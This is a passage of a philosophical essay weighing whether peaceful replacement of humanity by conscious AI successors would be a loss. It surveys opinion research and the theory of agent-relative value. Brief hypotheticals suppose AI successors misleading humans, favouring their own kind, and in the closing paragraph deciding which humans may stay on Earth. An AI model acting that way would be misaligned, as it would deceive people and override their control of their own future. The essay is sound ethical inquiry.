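The result for the wonderful future is just as ambiguous. Far more people thought extinction was the worse step when they were told about this future, but successors could also enjoy the absence of war and sadness it described. Participants were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which successors could keep. The result therefore fits an impartial concern for good lives as well as it fits loyalty to humans. The zebra result is also open to two readings. People may feel less for dying zebras than for dying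 humans, as the researchers suppose, or they may already think an animal species is worth keeping for its own sake, as Frick thinks the panda is.

More recent surveys have asked whether human extinction would be bad at all. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66 per cent of 251 Americans in 2024 thought extinction within a century would be bad. About 7 per cent thought it would be good and 27 per cent neither. A Chinese sample of 143 people gave similar answers, with 70 per cent calling it bad. When Americans ranked eight social priorities, extinction came sixth, behind issues such as healthcare and homelessness but ahead of transport and car crashes.

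Participants in Coleman and colleagues' study thought painful extinction would be worse than painless extinction, but on average considered both bad, so fear of suffering can't be the whole explanation. Their strongest reasons were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Successors could preserve much of the progress, and a peaceful ending would avoid the pain. Whether replacement would betray future generations depends on whether people think of the successors as the next generation, which the researchers didn't ask.

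### Conscious robots and other animals

Many polls about AI measure fear. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reported that two-thirds of US adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. A YouGov poll that October, described in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, covered similar fears. These answers don't show whether people would welcome a peaceful succession, since someone could expect AI to do great harm and still welcome one, or expect AI to be perfectly safe and hate the idea.

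*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 2,702 participants in which describing an AI as sentient did more to raise moral concern for it, while describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening. Successors would be both sentient and autonomous, so people might care about them and fear them at once. A survey that asked only whether people approved of successors could not distinguish concern from fear.

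In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 69 per cent of US adults supported a ban on sentient AI, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Cohen's principle similarly implies that we shouldn't build successors but should look after them if they exist. The ban's popularity also matters to anyone who hopes that humanity will choose its successors willingly. But people may support the ban for reasons other than loyalty, such as wanting to spare AIs from suffering.

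It is hard to get people to imagine conscious successors. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine robots identical to humans in appearance and mind. Most interviewees still preferred humans, and many said that living organisms had a value of their own or that robots would lack consciousness, a soul or empathy. In one experiment with 204 participants, some saw a picture of a person and were told it was an advanced robot. They expected to feel less comfortable with it than participants who were told that the same picture showed a human.

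The researchers think people deny robots mental qualities because they want to favour their own species. Some of this denial may be reasonable doubt, since philosophers would still disagree about whether a robot felt anything even if it behaved exactly like a person. Another of their experiments is better evidence of bias. People who read that robots worked in hazardous places were more inclined to deny that the robots could understand being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them, although a robot's job has no bearing on whether it understands harm. But people have a motive to dismiss a worker's pain that they may not have when they consider humanity's end.

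When De Freitas and colleagues described the robots as capable of consciousness, people felt more comfortable with them but still worried about human distinctiveness. That worry is closer to loyalty to humanity. But the experiments mostly presented robots as employees, and someone who wants a human receptionist may not mind if AI replaces humanity.

Research on animals can go further, because few people doubt that a chimpanzee feels pain. Caviola's *The Psychology of Speciesism* found that people were much more willing to help a severely mentally disabled human than a chimpanzee, even when they believed the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more.

 

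*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* found that people gave humans more moral protection even when the humans could no longer suffer. Pugh and colleagues expected that if everyone in a burning building were permanently unconscious, we would lose most of our reason to save them, but these results suggest that many people would disagree.

Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked 472 people to compare torture with killing. Participants thought it worse to torture an animal than to kill it, but for humans the gap shrank or reversed. Beliefs about the victims' minds explained part of the pattern, and the rest seemed to be an extra aversion to losing human lives. Species mattered less to their judgements about suffering. If the same attitude extends to humanity, people might accept that a successor's pain counts as much as a human's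 and still think that human lives have a special claim to continue. But the participants judged the killing of individuals, which a peaceful replacement would not involve.

None of these studies asked people to judge a peaceful replacement by conscious, happy successors. A fairer test could adapt Schubert's design by describing three futures in which everyone now alive lives out a comfortable life:

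- Humans continue and flourish for a million years.
- Humans choose to have no more children, and conscious successors flourish equally for a million years.
- Humans choose to have no more children, and nobody comes after them.

The gap between the first two futures would measure loyalty to humans, and the gap between the last two would measure how far successors made up for the loss. Researchers could then describe happier successors and see when participants changed their minds. They would also need to ask whether participants believed the successors were conscious. Another question would be whether participants thought the second future was worse or merely disliked it.

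### What a majority's preference could justify

Such a survey would help test Scheffler's prediction about how people would react to the end of humanity and Williams's claim that people already have a concept of loyalty to their species. The studies of animals support Williams's claim. But Williams also ties people's reasons to what they already care about, so Sutton may have no reason to share the majority's loyalty. A poll could measure how many people lack that loyalty, but it wouldn't show that any of them are mistaken.

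Showing that the majority was mistaken would be just as hard. Jaquet cites a link between speciesism and other prejudices, but that doesn't settle the question. Caviola, who helped to develop a scale of speciesism, adds that high scorers tend to score lower on empathy and open-minded thinking, but says that these findings are descriptive and the moral question is separate. The scale also measures attitudes to animals, and a vegetarian who had never looked down on anyone could still be deeply saddened by the thought of a world without people.

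*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 post, argues that people who build AI feel torn between the dangers of their work and their wish to be heroes, and that believing AI ought to replace humanity relieves this tension. If Jaquet's account of tribalism is a reason to distrust loyalty to humanity, this is a reason to distrust successionism among people whose careers depend on AI. Shiller's argument can still be judged on its merits, whatever its supporters' motives.

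Some philosophers would nevertheless treat a strong commitment to humanity as evidence. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a 2025 review of three books, Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong observe that certain ethical principles seem to imply that humans should have much lower priority, and that a reader committed to humanity might reject the principles for that reason. How much weight this response deserves depends on whether the reader would keep that commitment after reading a clear description of the successors' lives, which existing surveys don't provide.

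Public opinion bears more directly on who should decide. *Suicidal Compassion* argues that it would be undemocratic for a few people in AI companies to gamble with humanity's future based on values that most of the public rejects. That is a good objection to imposing successors on people, whether or not the public's loyalty is well founded. It does not count against the peaceful scenario, in which each generation chooses to have fewer children. If most people came to prefer artificial heirs, a loyalist who had relied on majority opinion would need another argument.

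## Whether partiality makes an outcome worse or only justifies resisting it

Someone loyal to humanity whose neighbours have all come to prefer AI successors could still say that she would hate humanity to end, that she is entitled to keep having children, or that the world would be worse without humans. The last claim is by far the hardest to defend.

Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, claimed the least. He held that it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable, because an actual person will then suffer. But he denied that the happiness a possible person would have is a reason to create them, so he could not defend humanity's future by counting the happy lives in it. He mentioned a possible duty to finish humanity's "important business", but ultimately relied on his personal preference for humanity to continue.

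Knutzen tries to turn this preference into a reason that other people could share. Some activities, such as art, are worth continuing but have no end point. Others, such as science, have a goal, and Knutzen thinks getting closer to it can be valuable even if nobody becomes happier. Humanity is then like a relay team whose race lasts many lifetimes, and the early runners share in any victory. This would make extinction bad from anyone's point of view. But if the goal is to understand nature, it is hard to see why humans must be the ones to reach it, and the successors might make faster progress.

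Other arguments for loyalty involve a similar trade-off. Successors have no reason to accept an argument that appeals only to humans, but an argument that everyone should accept usually rests on considerations that successors can satisfy or outweigh.

| Case | Strongest conclusion it supports | What a fair-minded successor would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett's and Panickssery's preferences | People who want humanity to continue may act on that wish | Only that some humans have the wish |
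| Williams's visitors | Humans may resist | That humans have this reason |
| Nozick's principle | Members of any species may favour their own | That humans may favour humans, as successors may favour successors |
| Agar's species-relativism | Humans need not make way | That human goods are worth pursuing for humans |
| A shared history (Hurka) | Humans may favour one another, and perhaps owe it to one another | The same, though successors might have joined that history |
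| Scheffler's collective afterlife | The last generations would lose something | That this loss counts, along with everyone else's gains |
| Cohen's existing value | There is some reason to keep humanity while it exists | That replacement destroys something worth keeping |
| Frick's final value | The end of humanity is a loss in itself | That replacement is worse in one respect |
| Hendrycks's formula | Humans must resist or go along, depending on the numbers | Only that humans have different weights |

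The loyalist wants a reason that belongs to humans and also makes replacement worse. No entry in the table gives her both, but some philosophers think she could have both if the goodness of an outcome depended on who was judging it.

### Three judges and two futures

Suppose a human, an AI successor and a visitor from another planet compare two futures. In one, humanity continues, with a total well-being of 100. In the other, humanity dies out peacefully and its AI successors have a total well-being of 150. The human and the successor each count their own kind's well-being double, while the visitor counts everyone's once.

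| Judge | Human future | Successor future | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 200 | 150 | Human future |
| Successor | 100 | 300 | Successor future |
| Visitor | 100 | 150 | Successor future |

The human and the successor agree about all the facts and follow the same rule, but they rank the futures in opposite orders. A theory on which everyone should bring about the outcome that is best from their own standpoint therefore needs a separate ranking for each agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Centered Teleology* makes this point about egoism.

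In 1982 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen suggested that people in different positions could rank outcomes differently and all be correct. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and observers in the two places can disagree without either being mistaken. He also asked why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from that of someone uninvolved. Sen thought that such values could still be objective, roughly because anyone who considers a given position should reach the same verdict about how things stand from there. If he is right, even an AI successor could truthfully say that the end of humanity is a catastrophe from the position of humans.

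Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, agrees that this rule need not be arbitrary. "Help your own child" applies in the same way to every parent, even though each has a different child to help. But he rejects the comparison with Everest. People see the mountain differently because different patterns of light reach them. If Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg, Jones may call it terrible while Smith calls it a shame, but they are considering the same broken leg, and Regan finds nothing in the moral case that corresponds to the light.

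Regan also asks why anyone should act on the ranking that goes with their own position. A human can truthfully say that the end of humanity is terrible from a human position and welcome from a successor's. If both judgements are equally correct, "the human position is mine" doesn't obviously explain why she should act on one rather than the other. Regan concedes that this objection is weaker than his others and might seem to beg the question against Sen. A parent would probably find "he's my son" a perfectly good answer. But that answer is good because it gives the parent a reason to act, and the relative ranking adds little to that reason.

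The theory also gives people bad reasons to mislead one another. Suppose a successor asks the last human whether it should sacrifice much of its own civilisation to bring humanity back from frozen embryos. If the plan leads to a worse outcome in the successor's ranking but a better one in the human's, the theory implies that the successor should refuse and that the human should advise it to go ahead. The theory would need an extra rule against deception to require honest advice.

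Loyalty on both sides can even be self-defeating. Suppose humans and successors can each give either 3 units of well-being to their own kind or 5 to the other, and cannot make a binding agreement. If each counts its own kind double, the 3 units are worth 6 to it, so each helps its own and ends up with 3. If both had weighed everyone's well-being equally, each would have ended up with 5.

### Better than what, and for whom

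Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, doubts that "good relative to me" means anything people already understand. People know what it means for an outcome to be good, or good for somebody. A tax policy, for example, can be good for a politician's friends without being good. But "good relative to me" must mean something else, since I may be required to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for me. In the peaceful scenario, humanity's end need not be bad *for* any human, so it would be false to call it a "catastrophe for us" in the everyday sense.

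"From our point of view" doesn't help much either. In ordinary speech it often describes what people believe, so "replacement is worse from our point of view" would mean that humans think it is worse, and they might be wrong. Schroeder suggests replacing "good relative to" with the made-up phrase "orange relative to". If we have no independent grasp of "good relative to", then telling people to bring about whatever is best relative to themselves is no more informative than telling them to bring about whatever is most orange relative to themselves, and nobody finds that second instruction attractive.

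He doesn't claim to have proved that there is no agent-relative value. He argues that Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative *reasons* is uncontroversial, but that talk of relative *value* was then introduced without a separate defence. A loyalist can accept all this and still say that humans have reason to preserve humanity, because that claim doesn't need any special ranking of worlds. She only has to give up the suggestion that they have this reason because the human future is better.

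The philosopher Douglas Portmore hoped that ranking outcomes relative to the person choosing could preserve the attractive idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best available outcome. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, argues that it cannot. People who like that idea presumably mean the outcome that is simply best, not the one that is best relative to the chooser.

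A more promising proposal defines value by the attitudes that fit it. One outcome is better than another if it is fitting for *everyone* to prefer it, and better relative to Jon if it is fitting for Jon to prefer it. Schroeder points out that if one outcome is better than another, it must be fitting for everyone, including Jon, to prefer it, so it is also better relative to Jon. A loyalist who accepts both definitions therefore can't say that replacement is better overall but worse relative to humans.

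She could reply that if it is fitting for humans to prefer a human future, then it isn't fitting for everyone to prefer replacement, so replacement isn't better. But by the same reasoning the human future isn't better either, because it is fitting for the successors to prefer theirs. This argument would block Shiller's claim that the successors' future would be better, but it would also mean she couldn't call replacement a catastrophe in any sense that the visitor should accept.

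But the argument proves too much. It is fitting for a father to prefer that his daughter survive a fire rather than two strangers, yet most people would still say that two deaths are worse than one. They seem to rank outcomes by what it is fitting for someone with no stake in them to prefer. In the example, that person is the visitor, and human loyalty doesn't change the visitor's ranking. The ranking would change only if humanity had a value that the visitor should also recognise, as Frick thinks it does.

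Regan comes close to a modest alternative, though he doesn't pursue it. The closest he can come to making sense of the claim that Tommy's broken leg is worse from Jones's position is to say that Jones ought to *care* more about it than Smith does. Likewise, humans might have reason to mourn humanity more deeply than anyone else would, even if its absence made the world no worse.

### The price of a fixed bonus

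If the value of lives adds up, counting human lives for more, whoever is judging, makes the human future better only when the extra weight is large enough to offset the number of successors. Suppose 10 billion humans could live, or a trillion successors with equally good lives. The human future is then better only if each human life counts for more than 100 successor lives (1 trillion ÷ 10 billion). For any finite weight, a large enough number of successors would outweigh the humans.

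| Successors, with lives as good as human ones | Weight each human life needs if well-being adds up | Weight it needs if only the average counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | More than 1 | More than 1 |
| 1 trillion | More than 100 | More than 1 |
| 1,000 trillion | More than 100,000 | More than 1 |
| 10⁵⁸ | More than 10⁴⁸ | More than 1 |

The table holds the number of humans fixed, which slightly disadvantages them. If either civilisation could spread through the same region of space, the number of humans would grow too, and the weight needed would depend on how efficiently each kind turned resources into well-being. On Hong's figures, successors would be 1,000 times as efficient, so humans would get every resource under a weight of 1,001 and none under a weight of 999. A fixed weight is therefore a poor way to defend a shared world, because it supports sharing only if it is exactly 1,000.

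The weights would also have ugly results outside the choice between two futures. A rescuer who gave one human more weight than 100 successors should save one human from a fire and let 100 successors burn. Few people who regret the end of humanity would want to defend that choice.

The loyalist could instead give the bonus to humanity as a whole, so that its survival is worth some number of extra lives. For the survival of 10 billion humans to outweigh a trillion successors, the bonus would have to exceed 990 billion lives. It wouldn't affect whom to rescue from a fire unless the last humans were in it. But a larger number of successors would still outweigh the bonus, and the survival of a few thousand humans on a reserve might be enough to secure it.

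A bonus that no number of successors could outweigh would have to be unlimited. That would amount to the extreme view in Scheffler's footnote, that any future with humans is better than every future without them. Scheffler doubts this view but doesn't argue against it.

He would have reason to hesitate, because on that ranking a hundred humans starving in a bunker would be better than a trillion flourishing successors. Any reduction in the risk of extinction, however small, would also seem to be worth any sacrifice, even of most living humans. A loyalist who loves people should find this at least as troubling as the successors would.

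### When more lives are not better

The fixed bonus fails because each extra successor adds the same amount of value, an assumption many philosophers reject for reasons unrelated to AI. *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson 1967) responds to the common objection that utilitarians must have as many happy children as possible, which Narveson thinks rests on a mistake. On a "person-affecting" view, morality concerns how well things go for people who will actually exist, and a happy life that never starts leaves nobody worse off.

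If merely possible beings have no claim to exist, a trillion possible successors can't outweigh 10 billion humans, and the loyalist doesn't need to give humans extra weight. But possible humans have no claim to exist either. Narveson (1983) argues in *On the survival of mankind* that neither contract theories nor libertarian ones can establish a basic obligation to keep humanity going, because people who don't exist can't take part in contracts or hold rights against the living. So on this view humans may carry on or stop. The view defeats the argument that humanity must make way for successors, but it doesn't imply that humanity's doing so would be a catastrophe.

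Handfield notes in *A good exit* that theories of this kind tend to imply nothing is wrong with casually bringing about much worse lives for future people, as long as these are different people from those who would otherwise have existed. A loyalist who adopted such a theory to avoid Shiller's argument might also have to give up condemning a generation that ruined the climate.

Averages avoid that problem, but they protect humanity only against being outnumbered. If successors were 10 per cent happier than humans, each human would need a weight above 1.1 for replacement to count as worse, and if they were 100 times as happy, a weight above 100. Handfield also describes an unattractive consequence of average views. On these views, it can be better to add one person whose life is so bad that she would prefer never to have lived than to add many people with modestly good lives, if the larger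 group would lower the average more.

The loyalist could instead let each extra life count for less than the one before, so that the total value of a population never exceeds a ceiling. If no number of successors could be worth more than 100 billion human lives, then 10 billion humans plus a bonus for humanity worth slightly more than 90 billion lives would always outweigh them. But she would have to explain why the ceiling belongs at that level, and accept that near it another billion joyful lives hardly matter.

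Frick's view and Hendrycks's formula don't settle the matter by numbers either, and they are more natural defences than a huge bonus. But the visitor could compare the two civilisations on their merits and still prefer the successors'.

### Mourning an end that harms nobody

Even if the loyalist can't show that replacement would be worse, her grief need not be a mistake. Timmerman argues in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that people could reasonably lament an infertile world even if no one's life went worse because of it.

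Timmerman thinks that most people's lives could go well even if humanity were infertile. Relatively few people have jobs that mainly benefit future generations, and a cancer researcher whose work had lost its point could fight global poverty instead. He is also sceptical that ordinary projects would lose value. In his example, Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she learns that humanity is infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much before it melts, so he doesn't see why she should think it worth less.

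One remaining reason for lament is that the world will contain less good than people had reason to expect. Timmerman imagines that we have overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings will soon evolve on a distant Planet X and live well for hundreds of millions of years. Then astronomers discover that a black hole will destroy the planet before they evolve. It would be odd to feel nothing at this news, even though nobody is worse off.

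A great loss can have no victim, so the loyalist is right to reject the argument that a peaceful ending can't be a catastrophe merely because it harms nobody. But Planet X is a loss because of all the good lives that will never happen there. In the peaceful scenario, good lives do happen on Earth, and they may be better than anyone expected. Our reason to be sad about Planet X is therefore, to that extent, a reason to be glad that the successors arrive.

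Timmerman's other reason suits the loyalist better. In the example, the Griswolds spend years studying art to prepare for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they had planned. They can still be sorry about the Louvre, because they had organised part of their lives around seeing it. Similarly, a couple who had always imagined human grandchildren might love an artificial one just as much and still regret what they had given up.

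This kind of regret depends on what people expect and want. Someone who had assumed since childhood that her heirs would be artificial would lose nothing in this sense, even though humanity would still be extinct. Timmerman says that his principles capture only part of what makes such feelings appropriate, so the loyalist can add that love of humanity makes grief fitting too. But the Griswolds can feel this regret and still be glad, on the whole, that things turned out as they did.

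Handfield doubts that humanity itself would be the victim if it ended early. He compares two imaginary human species whose members have equally good lives. One is packed into a short period at the population density of a great city, and the other is spread thinly over a much longer history. He sees no reason to think that the long-lived species did better. He also quotes the philosopher James Lenman, who finds no obvious parallel between a person who dies young and a species that ends early.

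### When loyalty wrongs the successors

How strong someone's loyalty to humanity can permissibly be depends on how she acts on it. For example, she wrongs no AI successor by having human children before any successors exist, however strong her loyalty is.

She can wrong the humans she creates, however. Handfield models each generation's well-being as the sum of its private goods and the shared goods it gets from later generations carrying on its projects:

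*w* = *p* + *s*

Suppose the last generation on a dying planet has private goods of 6, and having children would add shared goods of 3. The parents would gain, but the children would have a well-being of −5, and it would be better if their lives had never started. Handfield suggests that extinction could be compulsory if creating such lives harms the people who live them. The children in the peaceful scenario would have good lives, but the example shows that even a duty to continue the species would have limits.

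Once successors exist, humans are much more limited in what they may do to prevent their replacement. Schroeder discusses the common belief that Franz should not commit a murder even to stop two other people from committing one each. This belief is about what Franz may do and doesn't imply that one murder is worse than two. Similarly, a human could be convinced that the end of humanity would be the worst thing that ever happened and still have no right to kill successors to prevent it.

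Favouring humans in smaller ways is harder to judge. A mother who buys her daughter piano lessons does nothing wrong to the child next door, but she would if she paid for them with his lunch money. Humans who kept the Earth for themselves, and left successors enough energy and space to live well elsewhere, would be more like the mother who spends her own money. If they enslaved successors or switched them off to save electricity, even great love for humanity would not excuse them. If successors decided who could stay on Earth, humans would have to hope that the successors accepted the same limits.
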